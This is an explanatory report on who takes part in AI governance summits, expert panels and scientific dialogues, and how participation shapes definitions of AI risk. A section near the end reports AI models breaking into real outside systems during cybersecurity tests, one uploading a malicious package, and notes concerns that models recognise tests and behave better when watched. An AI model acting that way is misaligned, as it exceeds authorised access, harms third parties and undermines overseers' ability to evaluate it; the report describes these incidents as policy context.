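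At the Bletchley summit, the governments came from a wider range of places than the experts. Of the 27 visiting governments, 17 were from outside Europe and North America (counting Türkiye), including three from Africa and one from Latin America. Of the 86 companies, universities and civil society bodies, 12 were based outside those two regions. Governments such as Kenya's and Indonesia's could therefore sign the declaration, but the specialists who explained the risks were mostly American, British or European. The New Delhi summit was probably more representative, though nine of the 13 pavilions at its exhibition were European and one represented all of Africa.

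### No seat for the unions

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress organised it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They gave examples of things that were already happening, such as an algorithm firing someone or marking down a loan applicant because of their postcode.

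The attendance list supports the unions' complaint that they were absent from the summit. It is less clear that their absence explains the content of the declaration, which mentions employment as an area where people use AI but does not mention job losses. Officials already knew about that concern because participants in the government's consultations had raised it before the summit. A union delegate could have objected in person, but only governments negotiated the text.

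Connected by Data also recruited a People's Panel of eleven members of the public. They spent the week at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London, and then gave their verdict on AI, according to Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*. They wanted citizens to have a part in governing AI and workers to get help as their jobs changed. These priorities differ from the declaration's plans for testing frontier models. But the panel had also heard different speakers, so the difference could come from the members' backgrounds or from the week's programme. The panel reported after governments had agreed the declaration, too late to affect it.

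### In the room after the text was written

Several civil society groups that took part in the Bletchley roundtables also objected. In a statement quoted by the Deccan Herald, they criticised the treatment of a "narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts. Like everyone else at the roundtables, they came too late to change the declaration.

The US Senate invited unions from the start. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 participants. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first one, along with the heads of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the American Federation of Teachers. Later sessions covered the workforce, elections, privacy, copyright and extreme risks, a much wider agenda than Bletchley's.

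The four senators published their policy roadmap in May 2024. It encouraged consultation with unions and left most regulation to the Senate's committees. Its firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. Unions and companies had both attended the senators' forums, but this figure came from a 2021 report by a national commission, which former industry leaders had helped to write. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. Advocacy groups replied with a "shadow report" complaining that the roadmap favoured industry.

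Civil society groups had far more room to take part in New Delhi. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, helped 52 civil society leaders to attend, most of them from poorer regions, and one of its side events drew over 400 people. Yet *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers shut civil society out on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were there. It describes a "participation paradox", in which campaigners speak on a growing number of panels but still have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. The network, where Hickok works, also reports some influence on the commitments about AI in more languages. If so, this is a modest exception, because those commitments are voluntary.

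Some people missed the summit entirely because of its dates. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who pointed out that the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

### Present, with the subject missing

People can also attend a meeting that never discusses their subject. Indian digital rights groups wanted to discuss how the state uses AI. Gupta points out that India's AI policy documents leave out policing and welfare, where an error can put an innocent person in jail before trial or deny a family its food rations. In a keyword count he describes as rough, he found that "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main plenary sessions, while "innovation" and "growth" were common. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New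 Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, agrees that rights got little space but relies on an analysis by Gupta's organisation, so does not independently confirm his finding. Amnesty International made a similar complaint in *Global/India* (2026), that engagement with civil society on rights was "woefully absent from the start".

Researchers who worry about extreme risks had a similar experience in New Delhi, where they could speak but the declaration left those risks out.

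Workers had little representation at the summit, although Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* lists AI's effect on the labour market among the key topics. The summit held a roundtable for chief executives but nothing of the same rank for labour leaders. The declaration treats workers mostly as people who need new skills. Union leaders would probably have supported training, but they might also have asked who decides whether to replace a job, as New York's teachers did when they backed human review.

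An invitation would have solved only the British unions' problem. Campaigners in New Delhi needed to see a draft weeks before the summit, and the Indian rights groups needed a host willing to discuss its own police.

### What do other experts worry about?

Who attends an expert meeting matters less if different experts would have produced the same list of dangers. The largest recent survey of experts on this question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between, so they can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risks came from a review of 74 earlier lists. Each expert judged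 how severe the risks in their own field would be over the next five years, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

| Highest-rated risks | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
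| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The five severity scores are so close that their order means very little. Three of the five risks overlap with dangers named at Bletchley. The other two, races between developers and concentration of power, are not named in the Bletchley declaration and concern the behaviour of the companies and governments that attended. Even with pragmatic countermeasures, the experts gave environmental harm a 12 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic, and inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance, about the same as for weapons.

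The experts were specialists in AI risk, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. They still covered jobs and the environment because the questionnaire included them. This suggests that what experts are asked can matter as much as who is asked. The design of a questionnaire can also exclude a subject. The researchers listed the welfare of AI systems among the 24 risks, but their scale had no category for harm to an AI system. Several experts did not know how to answer, and the researchers left the scores out of their main charts.

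The wording of a question also affects how risks rank. When all the experts could choose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so there was some agreement but no consensus.

Saeri and colleagues report pooled ratings in the main study, so they do not directly test whether, for example, industry and civil society experts disagree. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is a better test of how a group's makeup affects its views, because it surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about the same 18 risks. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than the experts did, and they wanted slower development.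 Both groups preferred international oversight to leaving the matter to companies or national governments. This suggests that a meeting of voters might ask for stricter rules than a meeting of experts, but would not necessarily worry about different risks.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how some experts come to agree. It describes a community that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. The community recruits and trains people through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. It fits Haas's idea of an epistemic community better than most groups given that label, because its members share moral convictions as well as beliefs about causes. This shared background helps explain why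 the specialists available to the British government in 2023 already had a common account of the danger. It doesn't show that the account was wrong, or that ministers accepted it only because everyone they asked had the same background.

### The same host with different guests

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2017 Asilomar conference, held a closed meeting in New Orleans. About 90 people came, among them church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that they did not know who else was invited until they walked in. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests had dominated other events through their size and money.

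The meeting produced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles. At least 94 per cent of those present supported each position. The institute also hosted the Asilomar meeting, where it required 90 per cent agreement, so the two texts had similar levels of support.

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | New Orleans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself | "Strict safety and control measures" | Nobody should design systems that can do this autonomously |
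| Superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and everyone's benefit | Prohibited until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Developers' responsibility | A moral stake in how people use their systems | Legal liability, and criminal penalties for some executives |
| Children and families | Not mentioned | Several principles |

The heads of research at Google and OpenAI probably would not have voted for the right-hand column. But over nine years the host had changed its views as well as its guest list. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran companies racing to build general AI. He opened the meeting by warning of a "race to replace" people, according to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, and the phrase also appears in the declaration's preamble. The clause on superintelligence closely follows a public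 statement that the institute had organised three months earlier, in October 2025, so that clause, at least, cannot have originated in New Orleans.

The participants more plausibly influenced the passages on children, family and faith. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped with the drafting, and told Nguyen that her union's guidelines for AI in schools were already similar. The institute had also talked to her for months beforehand. It may have learned from the people it later invited, or invited people who already agreed with it, and these are hard to tell apart from outside.

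The institute later polled voters, and between 69 and 80 per cent supported each of the declaration's main ideas. Javorsky took this to confirm that the meeting had been representative. The poll shows that the ideas are popular, but the institute ran it, and almost anyone would agree with keeping humans in charge. The list of attendees remains private, so nobody can count who was missing from New Orleans the way one can for Bletchley.

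### Why a bigger summit said less about severe risk

The New Delhi summit had thousands of times as many people as the Bletchley summit, and its declaration did not mention severe risk. This is weak evidence that wider participation pushes such risks off the agenda, because governments had nearly settled the text before the summit opened. Exhibition visitors and most panel speakers had no part in writing it.

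The number of governments could have affected the declaration. A text that needs more than 80 signatures has to survive more objections than one that needs 28, and the American delegation was openly hostile to global rules. Both pressures would weaken the whole text, not just the parts on safety. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives instead of firm commitments. The summit therefore shows something about how governments bargain in large numbers, but very little about what would happen if a wider range of people helped to write a definition of AI risk, because that didn't happen there.

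### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Many critics of Bletchley made the stronger claim that warnings about human extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, others read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those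 outcomes would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could easily be chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

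Only one result fits the critics' claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. It was probably noise, since the larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. However, reading five headlines once is much less exposure than years of news coverage.

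The experiments also can't settle a dispute about summits, because they measured individuals' worries rather than institutions' priorities. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about biased software. But if a government office assigns six of its ten testers to biological weapons, it has only four left for discrimination, and a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between individuals' attention and institutional agendas. Nobody has run an experiment on ministries, so the evidence about them comes from cases.

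The evidence is mixed on whether systemic risk displaces discrimination in the definition of AI risk. EU legislators added rules on systemic risk to a proposal that already covered biased hiring and welfare systems, and kept both. The code of practice for the largest models looks more like displacement, because its drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory risks and kept weapons and loss of control.

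By February 2026, official texts had largely stopped discussing extinction, and growth and investment had taken its place. Hickok and colleagues found that the New Delhi declaration fell short on human rights. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, rights and discrimination should have received more attention once it stopped. The change of government in Washington complicates the comparison, but the comparison does not support the idea that the two sets of concerns mainly compete.

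### Risks without a constituency

One argument for a narrow guest list is that small groups with a shared vocabulary can agree quickly, as the biologists did in 1975 when they kept to laboratory safety. The Deccan Herald article calls Bletchley exclusive, but also describes it as the closest any summit came to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. But giving three of 100 seats to trade unionists would not make a meeting unwieldy. And in New Orleans, 90 people who disagreed about nearly everything else in politics settled on 33 principles within three days. They had an easier task than Bletchley's diplomats, since the host had picked people who were already worried, and they did not have to persuade any company or government.

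Another argument is that severe risks need special treatment because nobody represents the victims. Workers have unions and patients have associations, but the people who might die in an engineered pandemic in 2035 cannot organise because they don't know who they are. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and effects on relationships. A summit that set its agenda by public concern might never discuss existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that this would be a mistake, because the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, few people would board an aeroplane with a one per cent chance of crashing, even though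 the same chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella.

This justifies putting severe risks on the agenda, but not keeping other subjects off it. These risks also had no shortage of advocates in 2023. The Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience all had places at Bletchley, while the Trades Union Congress had none. Those three groups did, however, lack a large membership that could worry a politician at an election.

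The New Orleans declaration puts a ban on superintelligence in the same text as protections for children and workers. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, and more alongside other unions and churches. However, the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so they can care about some much more than others. A teachers' union will certainly lobby for the rules on chatbots and children, but it has yet to show whether it would put the same effort into the ban on superintelligence.

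## Do standing panels and repeated dialogues achieve more than single meetings?

Some of the work that began around the Bletchley summit has continued between summits. Yoshua Bengio has led two full editions of the scientific report that governments commissioned there. The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel, Singapore has twice brought safety researchers together, and Chinese and Western scientists have kept meeting in private. These groups can revise their account of the danger as AI changes, which a single summit cannot do. Their influence on governments is harder to find. The clearest example so far is the wording that California's legislators took from the first edition of Bengio's report, by way of the state's own experts.

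### Who controls the text

About 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content.

The UN panel has 40 members. The Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 applicants, with at most two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July.

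Singapore's government organised scientific meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. Each led to a "Singapore Consensus" on which safety research is most urgent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the second version.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise the evidence on advanced AI | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Agree on priorities for technical research |
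| Governments' role | Nominate advisers | Set the scope and appoint the members | Singaporean officials helped to run and write it |
| Companies' role | Comment on drafts | Some members come from the private sector | Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and others contributed |
| Advice to governments | None | None | Research priorities only |

Unlike with the IPCC, governments do not approve a summary line by line for any of these. This protects the scientists, but it also means no government has accepted the findings as its own.

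Some people still doubted the UN panel's independence. Before the panel had published anything, Ukraine objected that the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank, and Britain asked the members to publish their working procedures. A week after the report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it "does not establish its independence". The report lists the members' countries but not their employers, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. This does not show that anyone interfered, but readers have little means of checking.

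The three efforts also have people in common. Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the steering committee of the third. At least four other members of the UN panel worked on the 2025 edition of his safety report. When the three efforts' conclusions agree, it is partly because the same people wrote them or because one group used another's work.

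### The same harm under different headings

The Singapore and UN reports came out in the same month, and both raise concerns about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They differ more in how they classify a problem, and therefore in the solutions they propose.

| Problem | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | UN panel, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Malicious use | A threat to the rights of women and children | Too few filters and shared technical standards |
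| Biased decisions | Malfunction | An alignment failure and a human rights problem | Not a priority area |
| Job losses | Systemic risk | A question of who gains and who loses | Not a priority area |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | An unsolved security problem | A priority area for research |

Some apps can turn a photograph of a journalist into a nude. In Singapore, researchers asked how to remove this ability from a model so that nobody can easily restore it, and how to get companies to adopt tools that detect such images. The UN panel noted that people use these images against women journalists, which can drive women out of public life. Engineers can work on the questions raised in Singapore, but stopping this abuse also requires courts and police.

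The UN panel's wider membership probably affected its list of risks. Its members describe machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software has translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in a sentence telling a patient what was in the drip. A model doesn't need dangerous capabilities to make this mistake, and a test in English would miss it. The members also define the divide between rich and poor countries as a difference in the power to influence how companies develop AI, as well as in access to it. They cite a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

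But the General Assembly had asked the panel's members to cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so the mandate may explain the breadth as well as the membership does. The largest omission is autonomous weapons and military uses of chemical and biological technology, which the members left out because the resolution that created the panel excludes military AI.

### "The floor of our concern"

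At the launch briefing, transcribed by the United Nations, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they do not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

The effect is visible in what the two July reports say about biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Singapore report that a major attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, agreed that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but called the extent of the risk "poorly understood". The evidence cannot have changed much between the two reports, but the mix of authors did. Many of those in Singapore were safety specialists, while the UN panel includes people who work on health, farming and education.

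Both statements could be true, since an attack may be possible while its likelihood remains unknown. But an official who read only the UN report would be less worried. The wider group's negotiation either removed a justified warning or corrected an exaggeration, depending on whether the specialists are right about the risk. The UN panel did keep the warning that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

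### What governments did with the findings

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text that governments had negotiated.

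Reporters at the launch had asked why the panel did not recommend, for example, an international body to test new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where states would take part. But the Dialogue, to which the scientists left the decisions, has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

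One idea does appear in both texts. The co-chairs' summary stresses the need to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, which closely resembles the panel's definition of the divide. This resemblance does not show that the idea came from the panel. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in the consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. On the day the General Assembly appointed the panel, China had also urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The governments may have influenced the scientists, or both may have been repeating an older demand.

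Safety is a better test of the panel's influence because it was not the governments' first priority. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where some participants thought the report had broadened the UN's account of AI from capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and could not see what would follow. So far, the evidence supports only a change in what UN delegates talk about.

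### The American objection

The United States let the General Assembly create the panel by consensus in August 2025. Six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

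This misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anyone, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. Climate scientists' reports did help to start treaty negotiations, so a government that wants no treaty on AI has reason to object early. Still, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. Two Americans sit on the panel, but by the panel's figures their country has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. A shared account of the risks will have limited effect if the government with the most power over the developers rejects the forum that receives it.

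### Could a research conference do better?

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of California's expert report, thinks scientists should look for consensus on their own ground. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, summarising it, and finding out what experts agree on. Researchers already do the first and the International AI Safety Report does the second, but he found nobody doing the third. (He wrote this before the UN panel existed.)

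NeurIPS is the largest annual gathering of AI researchers, with more than 16,000 people attending in 2024. Bommasani argues that a consensus has to be legitimate among scientists, which requires expertise and easy participation, and credible to outsiders, which requires freedom from pressure. He thinks the conference's size and reputation give it an advantage on both counts over summits, where politics intrudes. He proposes three cheap trials:

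- a working group that meets all year and reports at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey expert opinion or explain why studies conflict
- public debates, with surveys of participants beforehand and afterwards.

His examples are deliberately narrow. One is how to decide which models a law should cover, since researchers still disagree about thresholds based on training computation. A consensus on what each possible measure captures and how much it costs to apply would have helped legislators in California and Brussels, even if it had not produced a specific threshold.

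Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's role or that the field is too divided. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they built a consensus. The climate comparison is only partly convincing, because climate scientists shared physical models and a long temperature record, while AI researchers disagree about what their tests measure.

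He also concedes that AI companies fund the conference heavily and send many of its participants. He would manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those the conference uses for paper review. But a reviewer can step aside from one paper, while a working group on thresholds would affect every large developer at once.

The other weakness is the one Ressa described. Bommasani cites critics of the IPCC who argue that seeking consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a large conference might agree on how to run a test but reach no conclusion about whether anyone should build the model. Its conclusions would also have no official recipient unless a government asked for them.

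### Chinese and Western scientists in private

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble the Pugwash conferences more than the UN panel. Bengio and Stuart Russell have led them since October 2023 with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The first four meetings each ended in a public statement:

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety, and register powerful models |
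| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, for example against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, or helps to build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Plan internationally for serious AI incidents, and develop ways to verify compliance |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require developers to show that their systems are safe, and agree on red lines that others can verify |

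The proposals became more practical over time. A red line is of little use to two rivals if neither can tell whether the other has crossed it, and the later statements address that problem. The change fits Cross's idea that people who meet repeatedly can get further than strangers, but it could also just reflect developments in AI between the meetings.

The best evidence of uptake is in the scientists' own agenda. All four leaders sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which asks for research to define clear red lines on AI that can undermine human control. The report's contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba. Few other documents on AI safety have contributors from all of these companies.

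The signs are much weaker among governments. Ressa presented a public appeal for "red lines" at the General Assembly in September 2025, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres later named them as one of four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD. But European experts were arguing over red lines for AI in 2018, five years before the first of these dialogues. President Trump and President Xi met at a summit in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the second meeting, China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A Chinese government committee had used almost the same phrase in ethical norms in 2021.

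Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired that committee and also sits on the Singapore steering committee. Chinese participants in these meetings can therefore have direct access to people who write official policy, as some Soviet scientists at Pugwash did. It is harder to tell whether Xue takes Western arguments to Beijing or brings Beijing's existing position to the meetings.

### Scientists or break-ins?

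After the September 2026 summit, the United States announced an official dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The scientists had recommended international planning for incidents two years earlier, but the announcement also followed AI incidents that summer.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were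 real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide this. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These models treated the real world as a test. Researchers had mostly worried about the opposite problem, and both July reports warn that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The Singapore report did recommend confining agents to controlled environments, which is a suitable precaution here too, although the researchers had not described this reason for it.

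The incidents explain the timing of the US-China announcement better than the scientists' meetings do. The scientists had been making similar proposals since 2023, while the break-ins were new and could obviously cross borders. Officials could also be expected to want a channel for incidents after a series of them. In Kingdon's account, the scientists would have a smaller part, which was to have a proposal ready when the opening came.

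Even that smaller part is unproven. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so officials did not need AI researchers to suggest one. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI in 2026, including American controls on chips and the hacking abilities of the newest models. If the preparatory papers show that officials had agreed on the dialogue before 30 July, the incidents cannot have caused it. If an early draft of the incident channel cites the Venice statement, or a participant from Venice helped to write it, the scientists would deserve much more credit. The incidents are the more likely cause based on public information, but the evidence for this is mainly their timing.

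### When restraint looks like a cartel

Suppose the scientists persuaded everyone, and four companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months until a better test for biological weapons was ready. In the United States they might be breaking the law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Their customers could argue that they had paid for an older product because the companies had stopped competing. If a court put the loss at $5 a month, each subscriber would have lost $30. American law triples such damages, so ten million subscribers could claim $900 million. (The figures are invented.)

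Chatbot subscribers have already taken a version of this claim to court. On 18 September 2026 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement, because companies may independently hold the same opinion. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement.

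Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. Companies face much less legal risk if they ask a government to impose the delay, because American law generally protects joint lobbying, and a delay required by statute is not a private agreement.

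AI companies have to consider whether they could be liable for holding back, as well as for going ahead. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 worried about liability only for doing the research, since they mostly worked in universities and had no customers.

The antitrust risk to companies depends on what they agree to. Bengio and colleagues compare cooperation on AI safety to that between Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for orders. Sharing a test method is similar, but agreeing on a release date looks much more like a cartel. A shared risk threshold falls in between, because it may determine whether a product goes on sale. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep employees out of the most useful part of such a meeting.

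Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Guidance seems a sensible first step, because an exemption broad enough to cover any "safety" agreement could also protect companies trying to keep out a cheaper rival.

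### How often is often enough?

Repeated meetings have been most useful for correcting earlier work. In 2025 the Singapore scientists sorted research priorities into three groups: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. A year later they added a fourth, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The Bletchley signatories would have had to negotiate a new declaration to make such changes.

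The UN panel has worked fast. It first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings, and by Ressa's account wrote its report in about a month and a half, but the report's figures stop in May. The members described AI systems that violated safety instructions in laboratories, and four weeks after they published, Anthropic disclosed its first break-in of a real system. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

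*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested that each working group publish a report and then an update six months later, with special reports on urgent topics. The General Assembly chose a slower schedule of one report a year, but let the panel issue short briefs whenever it considers them necessary. The members have named child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects. A brief on the summer's break-ins would be a good test of whether the panel can respond to events.

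Working quickly also makes it harder to negotiate the wording. Forty people can agree on a short brief within weeks if the evidence is clear, but a disputed finding takes longer, and by then the AI models have changed. The panel's mandate allows it to report disagreements instead of resolving them, which could let it publish sooner.

A panel that reports regularly also needs a regular meeting at which to present its reports. Over 500 of the written submissions to the Geneva Dialogue asked for the process to continue, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*. So far the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will have nowhere to present its 2028 report.
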